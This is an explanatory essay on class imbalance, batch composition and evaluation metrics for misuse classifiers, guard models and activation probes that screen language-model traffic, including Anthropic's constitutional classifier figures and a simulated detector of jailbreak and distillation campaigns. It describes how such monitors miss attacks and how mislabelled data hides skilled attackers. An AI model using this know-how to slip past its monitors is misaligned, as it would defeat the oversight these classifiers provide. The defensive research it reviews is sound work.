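# Class imbalance and batch composition in the training of safety and misuse classifiers

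## What does a misuse classifier learn from, and how rare is misuse?

A misuse classifier is a program that monitors an AI system's traffic and flags requests or replies that could do harm, such as instructions for making a weapon or help with breaking into a computer network. Developers of large language models run these classifiers because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably. People keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusal. The developer can block a flagged exchange or send it to a check that uses more resources.

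Misuse classifiers learn from labelled examples. Positives are harmful examples that the classifier should flag, and negatives are harmless ones that it should let pass. A dataset's prevalence is its share of positives. Most people who talk to a chatbot want something harmless, so prevalence in real traffic is low, and a training set that copies real traffic holds few positives. A large gap between the numbers of positives and negatives is called class imbalance. Models usually learn from small groups of examples, called batches, and when positives are scarce, many batches contain none.

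Machine learning has many remedies for class imbalance, most of which were developed for other problems. How much imbalance they have to correct depends on how rare misuse is, and on whether it is rare in the traffic, in the training data or in the batch.

### Three kinds of detector

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further, on narrower data) to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known example, reads a prompt and produces the word "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. In *TWGuard* (2026), Chu, Wang and Huang fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on Taiwanese text because the original missed a lot of local slang. Guard models are flexible, but they require running a second language model on everything. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues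 at Anthropic, 2025) estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the inference cost.

Activation probes need far less computation. A language model turns each token it reads into long vectors of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those vectors as input. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers at each token and averages the results over the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes for the related task of recognising high-stakes conversations, whether harmful or not. Their probes performed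 about as well as monitors built on medium-sized language models, with about a millionth of the computation.

Some misuse can't be seen in any single prompt, so developers need detectors that judge a whole user session from usage data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists signals that such a detector could use, such as a run of near-duplicates of a request the system has already refused, or a sudden shift from innocent questions to executing code or trying to access sensitive data. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, built a detector that separates benign from malicious sessions and identifies the type of attack. He trained it on simulated sessions because no public labelled dataset of hostile use exists. The simulation also generated imperfect labels like those a real Trust & Safety team would have, and the detector scored far worse against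 these than against the true labels. Real session data therefore probably includes some misuse labelled "benign", which makes an already small class look even smaller.

### From labelled examples to a flag

Training starts from examples with labels: y = 1 for a positive, y = 0 for a negative. The classifier turns each input into a score, which for most of these detectors is a number p between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of harm. A loss function then measures how wrong the score is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is

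L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For each prompt, only one of the two terms is nonzero. With natural logarithms, the loss on a harmful prompt is 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 4.6 if its score is 0.01. The loss on a harmless prompt with a score of 0.01 is close to zero.

The training program averages this loss over a batch and computes the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. It changes the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch. For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score, before the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, is p − y. If the model gives a positive example p = 0.01, the slope is −0.99, and training raises the raw score. For a negative example with the same p, the slope is 0.01, and training lowers the raw score. One badly missed positive therefore counts about as much as a hundred such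 negatives, but only if it is in the batch.

Batch size varies widely. Chu and colleagues used 32 examples per update, which makes about 500 updates over roughly one pass through 16,267 examples. Cunningham and colleagues also used 32, for about 2,200 updates. Kramár and colleagues computed each of their 1,000 updates from the entire training set, largely because it was easier to load the activations once and keep them in memory. Every update therefore included every positive example. This is practical for a small probe on short prompts, but not for a guard model with billions of parameters.

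The detectors differ a little in where the loss applies. A probe has one output, so the formula applies directly. A guard model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct label word; Chu and colleagues recover a score from the probability of the first token. A gradient-boosted detector such as Lee's adds many small models one after another. Each is fitted to the errors left by the previous ones, usually over the full training set, so the detector mostly avoids the problem of empty batches.

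After training, someone picks a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall (the share of positives flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of negatives flagged).

### Four prevalences in one project

A misuse problem has at least four class ratios, which can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, though people often speak as if there were only one. TWGuard is a useful example because Chu and colleagues published enough information to work out all of them.

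- In real traffic, they started from about 25,000 conversations between users and TWLLM, an experimental Taiwanese chatbot. Removing duplicates left 21,012 prompts. Automatic toxicity and safety filters picked out 930 of these for human annotators, who found 48 harmful ones. That is 0.23% of the unique prompts, and it is a floor, since nobody read the other 20,082.
- In the training set, 7.18% of the 16,267 examples are positives, or about 1,170.
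- In a batch of 32, the expected number of positives is 2.3, but the actual number jumps around. If the draw is random, about one batch in eleven has none. Had the training set kept the 0.23% of the chat log, more than nine batches in ten would have none.
- In the test set, 20% of the 665 prompts are positives, a figure that the team took over from the original Llama Guard paper. There is a practical reason for a share like that: at 0.23%, a test set of this size would hold one or two harmful prompts, and no one could measure recall on it.

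The prevalence of misuse can differ between the training batch, the full training set, the test set and real traffic. Prevalence in the batch affects each individual update, while prevalence in the training set affects the base rate the model learns. Prevalence in the test set directly affects some published scores, notably precision, the share of flagged inputs that are actually positive. Only prevalence in traffic describes the conditions in which the detector has to work.

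### How rare is misuse in real traffic?

Chu and colleagues assembled their dataset so that its share of positives, 7.18%, would be comparable to the share in ToxicChat, an earlier collection of real user–AI conversations, so their description of it as the natural distribution of real conversations is generous. The set had 1,302 positives before they set the test data aside. A language model with its refusals removed produced 633 of these by rewriting harmless prompts into harmful ones. Another 621 come from the titles of posts on a Taiwanese bulletin board, written by people who were not talking to an AI. Only the remaining 48, under 4% of the positives, are harmful prompts that someone sent to a chatbot, and these come from the log.

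It seems unlikely that the filters missed enough harmful prompts for the log's true rate to be near 7%. A rate of 7.18% would mean about 1,500 harmful prompts in the log, so about 7% of the unread prompts would have to be harmful. Only 5% of the prompts that the filters singled out were harmful. Unless the filters were worse than picking at random, the true rate is well below 7%, though how far below is unknown. The rate also comes from one small chatbot and a definition of harm that includes hate speech and crude sexual requests, so requests for help with biological weapons must be far rarer.

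Large developers hold the logs that could show how rare misuse is, but the probe papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind make assumptions about prevalence without measuring it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic. When they estimate the compute needed for a small classifier to pass suspicious inputs to a larger one, they therefore count only the harmless inputs that are passed on. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, partly because attacks are very rare. (They write "true negatives" where they must mean attacks.) Both papers are surely right that misuse is rare, but neither gives a number, so an engineer can't tell from them whether to plan for one positive in a thousand or one in a million.

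The rate at which a classifier flags messages can differ greatly from the true rate of misuse when misuse is rare. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) gives an example from a related task, detecting hostile speech that users direct at an assistant. Its detector for hateful speech gave a raw prevalence of 0.010%. When a language-model judge checked the flags, nearly all were false alarms (people quoting or translating text, or writing fiction), and the corrected figure was 0.0002%, about fifty times lower. The study's detectors also missed cases, and four of 29 messages they had let through should have been caught. An accurate estimate has to correct for both kinds of error. Correcting for missed cases requires people to read a sample of traffic that no detector has flagged, which is slow and mostly turns up no misuse.

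### What published training sets look like

With so little to copy from, builders of training sets choose their own class mix, and they choose very differently.

Liu, Miao and colleagues at Ant Group (*DT-Guard*, 2026) pooled 1.9 million examples from public safety datasets and had a language model relabel them. When the model disagreed with the original label, they ran it three more times, and they labelled the example "borderline" if those runs also disagreed with one another. They then sampled the remaining 1.1 million examples towards a target ratio of 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline, to have enough harmful examples to learn from and enough safe ones to discourage needless refusals. Fang, Luo and colleagues (*SafeThinker*, 2026) trained a probe on 6,000 harmless examples from two general instruction datasets and 4,950 harmful ones from a red-teaming collection. They chose this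 ratio of 1.2 to 1 "to prevent class bias".

| Training set | Detector | Examples | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | guard model | 16,267 | 7.18% |
| Liu and colleagues | guard model | 811,897 | 39.06%, plus 5.51% borderline |
| Fang and colleagues | probe on a frozen model | 10,950 | 45% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | probes and partly retrained models | about 70,000 | 50% |

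Other builders balance the classes by design. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless version that typically differs by seven words. A separate label check flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Those pairs stayed in the dataset, so the real split is slightly uneven.

Even the most imbalanced of these sets has about thirty times the share of positives that the annotators found in the Taiwanese chat log. These detectors are hardly ever trained on data as imbalanced as real traffic, because their builders first collect or write more positives and leave out most of the available negatives. The drawback is that the models learn from data in which harm is much more common than it is in traffic.

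### Imbalance among kinds of harm

A training set can contain many harmful examples but very few of one particular kind. In DT-Guard's data, Liu and colleagues gave every example a safety label and an intent: normal, risky (unsafe content with no special technique) or attack (a jailbreak or similar trick). Attacks make up 10,972 of the 811,897 examples, or 1.35%. A random batch of 32 would hold about twelve unsafe examples, but about two batches in three would contain no attack. The set is more imbalanced for jailbreaks, which are what a determined misuser would try, than TWGuard's is for harm in general.

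Liu and colleagues sampled across nine categories of risk to keep common ones, such as prejudice and illegal activities, from crowding out sparse ones, such as politically sensitive content. But this only balances the categories someone listed, so a rare technique within a common category can still be crowded out.

The data in Cunningham and colleagues are split evenly between positives and negatives, but the positives are all attempts to get information about biological weapons. That suits a detector built only to catch such attempts. The data would be too narrow for a general misuse classifier, because none of the roughly 35,000 positives is a request for help with a cyberattack.

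The positives can also come mostly from one source. Before adding synthetic examples, Chu and colleagues had 621 positives from the bulletin board and 48 from the chatbot, and they reasonably worried that one source would dominate what the model learned about harm. That is partly why they generated the extra 633 from chatbot prompts. These additions even out the sources, but they reflect a language model's idea of how a harmless prompt turns harmful.

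## How is a detector of rare misuse measured?

Take a detector on a service that receives 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of them harmful. A harmful input is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if it gets through. A harmless one is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) if not. Engineers mostly work with three ratios of these counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
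- false-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

If the detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful inputs and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 90 / 1,090, or 8.3%, so a reviewer would find about eleven harmless inputs flagged for every harmful one.

On a test set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same detector makes 900 correct flags and one false alarm, so its precision is 99.9%. Precision changes with the class mix because it counts flags from both classes, while recall and FPR are each computed on a single class and stay the same. Accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly, is not useful here because this detector gets 99.90% of the million inputs right, while a program that never flags anything gets 99.99%.

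For prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here is the formula applied to the same detector at several prevalences, including those of TWGuard, the Taiwanese guard model.

| Prevalence | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | a balanced test set | 99.9% |
| 20% | TWGuard's test set | 99.6% |
| 7.18% | TWGuard's training set | 98.6% |
| 0.23% | harmful prompts found in the Taiwanese chat log | 67% |
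| 0.01% | the service above | 8.3% |
| 0.0001% | one harmful input in a million | 0.09% |

When positives are this rare, false alarms affect precision far more than missed cases. Perfect recall would raise the example's precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting the FPR to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. An FPR of 1%, which looks fine on a balanced benchmark, would produce 10,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.9%. A precision of 8.3% is plenty if a second classifier reviews each flag, but far too low if the system bans every flagged user.

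The scores also need adjusting for prevalence. A detector is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Suppose a detector is calibrated on data that is half harmful and then run on traffic where one input in 10,000 is harmful. If nothing else differs, a score of 0.9 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.09%. Correcting the scores doesn't change their order, so it can't improve recall at a given FPR.

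### AUROC, AUPRC and recall at a fixed FPR

Researchers often want to compare detectors without choosing one threshold. Plotting recall against FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so 0.3 is poor on a balanced test set but impressive if one input in 10,000 is positive.

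A more direct approach is to choose a tolerable FPR, such as 0.1%, find the threshold that produces it, and report the recall there.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve when classes are imbalanced. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for precision and recall using simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. A simulated detector's ROC curve looks the same in both cases. At one point on that curve, recall is 50% and FPR is 16%, which means 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Precision therefore drops from about 75% to about 25%.

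Two of their simulated detectors have the same AUROC, 0.8, so it can't be used to choose between them. They differ at the top of the ranking, where one has almost only positives and the other has many negatives mixed in. Recall at an FPR of 0.1%, calculated from the score distributions, is 17.8% for the first detector and 0.4% for the second.

The same thing can happen with real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested gene-finding software on 111 known genes for small RNA molecules and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of only 0.772, yet its AUPRC was about twice as high, at 0.106. Although genomics is a very different field, both measures are calculated the same way for misuse detectors.

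Many researchers have taken from such examples the rule that AUPRC is better whenever classes are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the rule. They found 424 papers that assert it, 167 of them without any citation. Their own argument starts from two identities:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

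Here E is an average over the positives, using each positive's score in turn as the threshold t. The flag rate is the share of all inputs that score above t. Both areas penalise negatives that outrank positives, but AUPRC divides the penalty by the flag rate, so it weights mistakes near the top of the ranking much more heavily.

The difference is large when positives are rare. Suppose the highest-scoring of the million inputs is harmless and the next is harmful. Swapping them raises the AUPRC by 0.005, if we estimate it in the usual way by averaging the precision at each positive. Now suppose the last of the 100 positives is at rank 10,000, just below a negative. Swapping those two raises the AUPRC by about 0.00000001. Either swap raises the AUROC by about 0.00000001.

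McDermott and colleagues are right that fixing a higher-ranked mistake of this kind helps AUPRC more if precision falls as the threshold drops, as it does for a sensible detector. Their theorem says this always holds, which is slightly too strong. In a ranking that has, from the top, four negatives, four positives, a negative and a positive, fixing the lower mistake raises the AUPRC by 0.011, while fixing the higher one raises it by only 0.010.

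They also show that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, they repeatedly made random changes to the ranking and kept whichever gave the best overall AUPRC. This lowered the AUROC within the 1% group. On four real datasets of personal records, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, and the bias towards the group with more positives grew as the gap between their rates widened. They didn't test misuse classifiers, but a guard model chosen by its overall AUPRC could similarly get better at spotting common kinds of harm, such as hate speech, while getting worse at spotting rarer ones, such as requests about weapons. Reporting recall for each kind of harm would reveal this.

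McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC where missing a positive is very harmful, because they expect the threshold to be low in such cases. I think this advice fits cancer screening better than misuse detection. Missing a request for help with a weapon may be very harmful, but a chatbot can't refuse one harmless request in twenty, so the threshold has to be high. If the FPR must stay below 0.1%, 99.9% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers thresholds that nobody will use.

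AUPRC gives more weight than AUROC to performance at the low false positive rates (FPRs) a misuse detector needs, but it depends on the test set's prevalence, so figures from different test sets are hard to compare. Recall at a fixed FPR is the most useful single figure for a misuse detector, and anyone with an estimate of prevalence can calculate precision from it.

Prompt injection, a related problem in which instructions hidden in outside text enter a model's input, provides a small example. *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, a blog post by the security vendor Zenity Labs, reports that a retrained detector had the highest AUROC of those compared, but another detector did better at an FPR of 0.1%. This is weak evidence because the post gives no recall figures for that comparison. The post's explanation is poor calibration, but that can't be the whole reason because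 rescaling the scores would not change the result. The retrained detector must have given too many harmless inputs some of the highest scores.

### How many test examples does a claim need?

Verifying a low false positive rate (FPR) takes many harmless examples. If the true rate is F, the chance that n independent harmless inputs cause no false alarms is (1 − F)ⁿ. For F = 0.1%, this falls to 5% at n = 2,994. A test with about 3,000 harmless inputs and no false alarms therefore bounds the FPR below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Bounding it below 0.01% takes about 30,000 inputs, again with no false alarms.

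Those are minimum sizes, and a good detector can easily fail such a test. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 harmless inputs. If the test produces one false alarm, it needs about 4,700 harmless inputs to support the same claim.

The margin of error on measured recall depends on the number of positives in the test set. If a detector catches 90 out of 100 positives, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. Another detector that catches 93 may be no better. Halving the margin takes four times as many positives.

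TWGuard's test set, with 133 positives and 532 negatives, would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on a recall of 90%. Even if a model raised no false alarms on the test set, the result could only rule out an FPR above roughly 0.56%. At the prevalence of the example service, an FPR of 0.56% would still produce more than 5,000 false alarms per million inputs. The test set is large enough to show that one guard model is much better than another, but too small to show that either is ready to block live traffic.

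These calculations assume independent examples. A hundred rewordings of one harmful request measure recall much less precisely than a hundred unrelated requests. If one input in 10,000 is misuse, finding 100 unrelated positives in traffic means reading about a million inputs. Most developers therefore write or generate their positives instead, so they measure recall on that kind of positive. If the negatives come from real users, a detector may also score well partly by learning to tell the two sources apart.

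### The operating points Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures for the classifiers that protect its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks Claude's output as it is generated.

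They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one with the highest recall on a set of jailbreak attempts, subject to three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of additional false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- an FPR of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries
- at most 5 percentage points of additional false positives on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless prompts.

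The guarded model refused 0.38 percentage points more of 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations than the unguarded model did. Its rules covered only chemical weapons. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. An earlier prototype, built to be as hard as possible to get past, refused about 44% of traffic.

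The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, describes the increase as not statistically significant. But the published error bars use a binomial formula for each refusal rate, although both rates come from the same sample of conversations. If the classifiers' only effect was to block 19 conversations that Claude would have answered, the increase is real, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

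*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter limit. For most comparisons, it set thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. The final system screens all traffic with an activation probe that takes little compute, then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model for a second check. In a month-long shadow deployment starting December 1, 2025, the system scored live traffic without acting on it and flagged 0.05% of queries.

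Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, presents the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the 2026 paper also gives a production refusal rate of 0.073% for its own version of the previous generation, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Much of the 87% drop probably comes from differences in thresholds, rules and traffic between the two papers.

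The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any correct refusals. The difference hardly matters for the FPR, because 0.05% is effectively an upper limit, but it matters a great deal for precision. A million queries would produce 500 flags. If 100 queries were harmful and the system caught 90, precision would be 18%. If only one were harmful, precision could be no higher than 0.2%. A flag rate is easy to publish because measuring it requires no labels, but it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

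An FPR measured on one set of harmless conversations also won't exactly match the FPR on another. Classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's traffic. The rate varies among users too. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student may be wrongly refused far more often than the average rate suggests.

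### When the labels are wrong

All these measures assume correct labels. Lee's simulated sessions make it possible to measure what happens when the labels are wrong.

Lee generated the usage log of a fictional language-model provider, Five Elements Inc., with a structural causal model, a program that computes each variable from its causes plus random noise. The simulator first picks a type of campaign, such as jailbreaking or distillation (harvesting a model's answers, often to train a competitor). It then picks who runs the campaign, from lone amateurs to nation-states, and how skilled they are. These choices determine how many accounts the attackers open, how they share internet addresses and how quickly they work.

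The simulation advances one day at a time. A distillation campaign uses about twelve accounts on average. These accounts first behave like ordinary users, then probe the model, and then collect answers systematically. The provider can limit or suspend accounts, and skilled attackers shift work to the accounts that remain. The campaign ends when the attackers have covered 80% of their target material or lost 70% of their accounts.

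For each session, the detector uses features such as request counts, timing, refusals, shared addresses and the account's activity over the previous seven days. Lee left out variables that would nearly reveal the correct label. In training, he gave extra weight to the rarer of the eight attack types. No account appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the training data predate the validation and test data.

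Each session has three labels:

- The true label records what the simulator knows. No real company has this.
- The investigated label records what an analyst eventually confirms. It is clean but late, typically by 14 to 90 days, and many attackers never get one. For distillation, analysts identify only 10% of sessions, with a median delay of about 90 days.
- The operational label comes from the provider's own enforcement, such as account suspensions. It is late as well, and it includes harmless accounts flagged by mistake, missed attackers and attacks assigned to the wrong type.

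Lee applied errors to whole accounts, since an analyst who decides that an account is malicious will usually reconsider its other sessions. For attacks that are malicious from the start, such as distillation, confirmation changes the label on every earlier session. For a jailbreaker who at first looked like a curious researcher, earlier sessions keep their harmless label. Lee also dropped everything after day 320, because recent attackers whose labels had not yet arrived would have counted as harmless. A team that tests its detector on last month's traffic has the same problem.

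He trained the detector on the operational labels and then scored it on the same test sessions against all three.

| Labels used for scoring | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall at 1% FPR | Precision at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.22% | 0.997 | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Investigated | 0.70% | 0.994 | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.842 | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

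AUPRC depends on prevalence, which differs between the rows, so some of the drop would happen even with perfect labels. Lowering prevalence from 3.22% to 0.70% multiplies the number of negatives per positive by 4.7, so at any given recall the share of flags that are wrong can grow by at most that factor. With the true labels that share averages 0.7%, so it would rise to at most 3.3%, and the AUPRC would still be at least about 0.97. The same calculation for the operational labels' prevalence gives at least 0.98. Nearly all of the fall to 0.609 and 0.313 therefore comes from label errors.

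Analysts have not confirmed most of the attack sessions, so these are marked harmless in the investigated labels. The detector correctly gives many of them high scores, and each one then counts as a false positive at the top of the ranking, which lowers AUPRC sharply. AUROC barely changes, because the unconfirmed attacks make up only about 2.5% of the sessions labeled negative.

The operational labels add the opposite error by marking some harmless accounts as attackers. The detector gives these accounts low scores, so they look like missed attacks and lower the AUROC too. If the detector ranks these accounts no better than chance, about 30% of the operational positives would have to be harmless to produce an AUROC of 0.842.

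Bad labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong threshold. At an apparent FPR of 1% on the operational labels, the detector flags about 1.5% of sessions. Precision measured on those labels is 36%, but well over 95% of the flagged sessions must be real attacks, given the detector's high AUPRC against the true labels. Since 3.22% of sessions are attacks, this threshold catches fewer than half of them. With the true labels, the team could have chosen a lower threshold and caught 99.3% of attacks at a real FPR of 1%.

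Lee set the error rates and delays by hand, so the study can't show how bad a real company's labels are. It also doesn't show how well the detector would do against real attackers. Lee calls the results against the true labels an optimistic ceiling, and he doesn't settle how much the detector just rediscovers rules he built into the simulator. The study's prevalence is also high, which raises precision. At one attack in 10,000, Lee's cautious assumption for individual transactions, a recall of 99.3% and an FPR of 1% would give a precision of about 1%.

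A more serious limitation is that the label errors are largely random within each type of attack. For example, the delay before a distillation account is labeled does not depend on the attacker's skill. A detector can learn a lot from such labels because the labeled attackers resemble the unlabeled ones. In reality, the most skilled attackers are probably the least likely to be labeled. A detector trained on labels with this bias could miss the same attackers that the analysts missed, and a test using those labels would not reveal the problem.

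A real team with an AUPRC of 0.313 therefore can't tell from the number whether its detector or its labels are at fault. People have to check the high-scoring sessions that were labelled harmless. In Lee's simulation most of these would turn out to be attacks, but in the study of hostile speech towards assistants, a similar check showed that nearly all the hate-speech flags were false alarms. The team also has to check a random sample of low-scoring sessions for attackers that both the detector and the labels miss.

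## Is the harm done by the class ratio or by the shortage of harmful examples?

*Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) argues that the problem is having too few positives, not rarity itself. It compares two sets in which 2% of examples are positive. The set of 1,000 has only 20 positives, which are too few to learn from, while the set of 100,000 has 2,000, which is enough.

Teams that train misuse classifiers usually have both a lopsided class ratio and few harmful examples, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. If the ratio causes the harm, teams can fix it with the data they already have, but if the shortage does, rearranging that data won't help much. Most of the evidence comes from statistical theory, political science and image benchmarks. Lee's simulated sessions are the only evidence here about misuse of language models.

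### What a change in the class ratio does to the scores

Let f₁(x) be the probability of input x among positives and f₀(x) its probability among negatives. For prevalence π, Bayes' rule gives the odds that x is harmful:

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds(x) = log[f₁(x) / f₀(x)] + log[π / (1 − π)]

Only the last term contains the prevalence, and it is the same for every input. So if the class ratio changes but the mix of inputs within each class does not, the log-odds for every input shift by the same amount.

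Suppose a team trains a detector on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then runs it on traffic where 0.1% of examples are positive. The last term is log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 in training and log(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.91 in traffic, so the team should subtract 6.91 from every log-odds. A score of 0.90 has a log-odds of 2.20, which the correction lowers to −4.71, a probability of 0.009.

The inputs stay in the same order, so only decisions that use a fixed cut-off go wrong, and moving the cut-off fixes them. In this example, an input's original score must be above 0.999 for it to be more likely harmful than harmless. A guard model's log-odds is the difference between its raw scores for the words "unsafe" and "safe", so the correction is a single subtraction.

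*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for the probabilities themselves. It works for any classifier whose probabilities are correct at the training prevalence. The formula is less useful when the deployment prevalence is unknown. If misuse makes up between one input in a thousand and one in a million, the constant to subtract lies between 6.91 and 13.82, and a score of 0.90 could correspond to a misuse probability anywhere from 0.9% to 0.0009%.

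### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Elkan's rule for the threshold starts from what each mistake costs. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless input and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, both measured against the correct decision. If an input has probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

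p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. If missing one harmful request is as bad as wrongly flagging 999 harmless ones, it is 0.001.

A team that leaves the threshold of a detector trained on balanced classes at 0.5 is implicitly assuming how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.001, so the team is acting as if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The team probably never chose this ratio, which may be about right for nerve agents but is surely wrong for crude jokes.

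Elkan also showed how to build a threshold into the training data. If the learning method uses a threshold of 0.5 and the desired threshold is p*, the team should multiply the number of negatives by p* / (1 − p*). For p* = 0.001 the factor is 1/999, which turns a training set with 0.1% positives into a balanced one. In theory, rebalancing has the same effect as moving the threshold. But deleting negatives discards data, and the team has to retrain if it changes its view of how bad each kind of error is. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and calculating the decision afterwards.

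Elkan argues for this advice using Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so a new class ratio changes only their estimate of the base rate. Decision trees choose nearly the same splits whatever the ratio, but pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown, is very sensitive to it. When all classes but one are rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes the tree to a single node that predicts the common class. The ratio does harm in this case, and changing the threshold can't undo it because every input gets the same score. Elkan recommends pruning little or not at all and smoothing the probabilities at the leaves.

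The cost rule needs accurate probabilities, which many classifiers don't give. Naive Bayes classifiers, for instance, tend to rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan suggests finding their threshold by experiment. A misuse team can do this by measuring the FPR on harmless traffic, which corrects for prevalence without a separate calculation.

The harm from a classification error can also differ from one example to the next. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. The harm from missed misuse varies at least as much, which is a reason to have separate thresholds for separate kinds of harm.

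### Correcting a sample with too many positives

Political scientists faced the same problem when they studied wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year, of which 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. They advise researchers to collect data on every war but only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correct for the altered ratio. By their account, researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs and reach much the same conclusions.

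Their model is logistic regression, which is also the simplest kind of activation probe:

log-odds(x) = α + β·x

Here β holds one weight, or slope, for each input feature, and α is the intercept. "Prior correction" means fitting this model to the altered sample and then subtracting from α the constant

log[π_train / (1 − π_train)] − log[π / (1 − π)]

where π_train is the prevalence in the sample and π the true one. This is the 6.91 from the example above. The slopes need no correction.

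The alternative is to weight the examples during fitting. The code in *Rare Events* gives each positive the weight π / π_train and each negative the weight (1 − π) / (1 − π_train). With a balanced sample and a true prevalence of 0.1%, these weights are 0.002 and 1.998. The statistics software Zelig offers both methods and accepts a lower and an upper bound for π, which is useful when the prevalence of misuse is unknown.

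King and Zeng correct a separate error as well. In small samples, logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events even when nobody has altered the class ratio. For a model with one predictor, R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* gives their approximation for the error in the intercept:

bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / [nπ(1 − π)]

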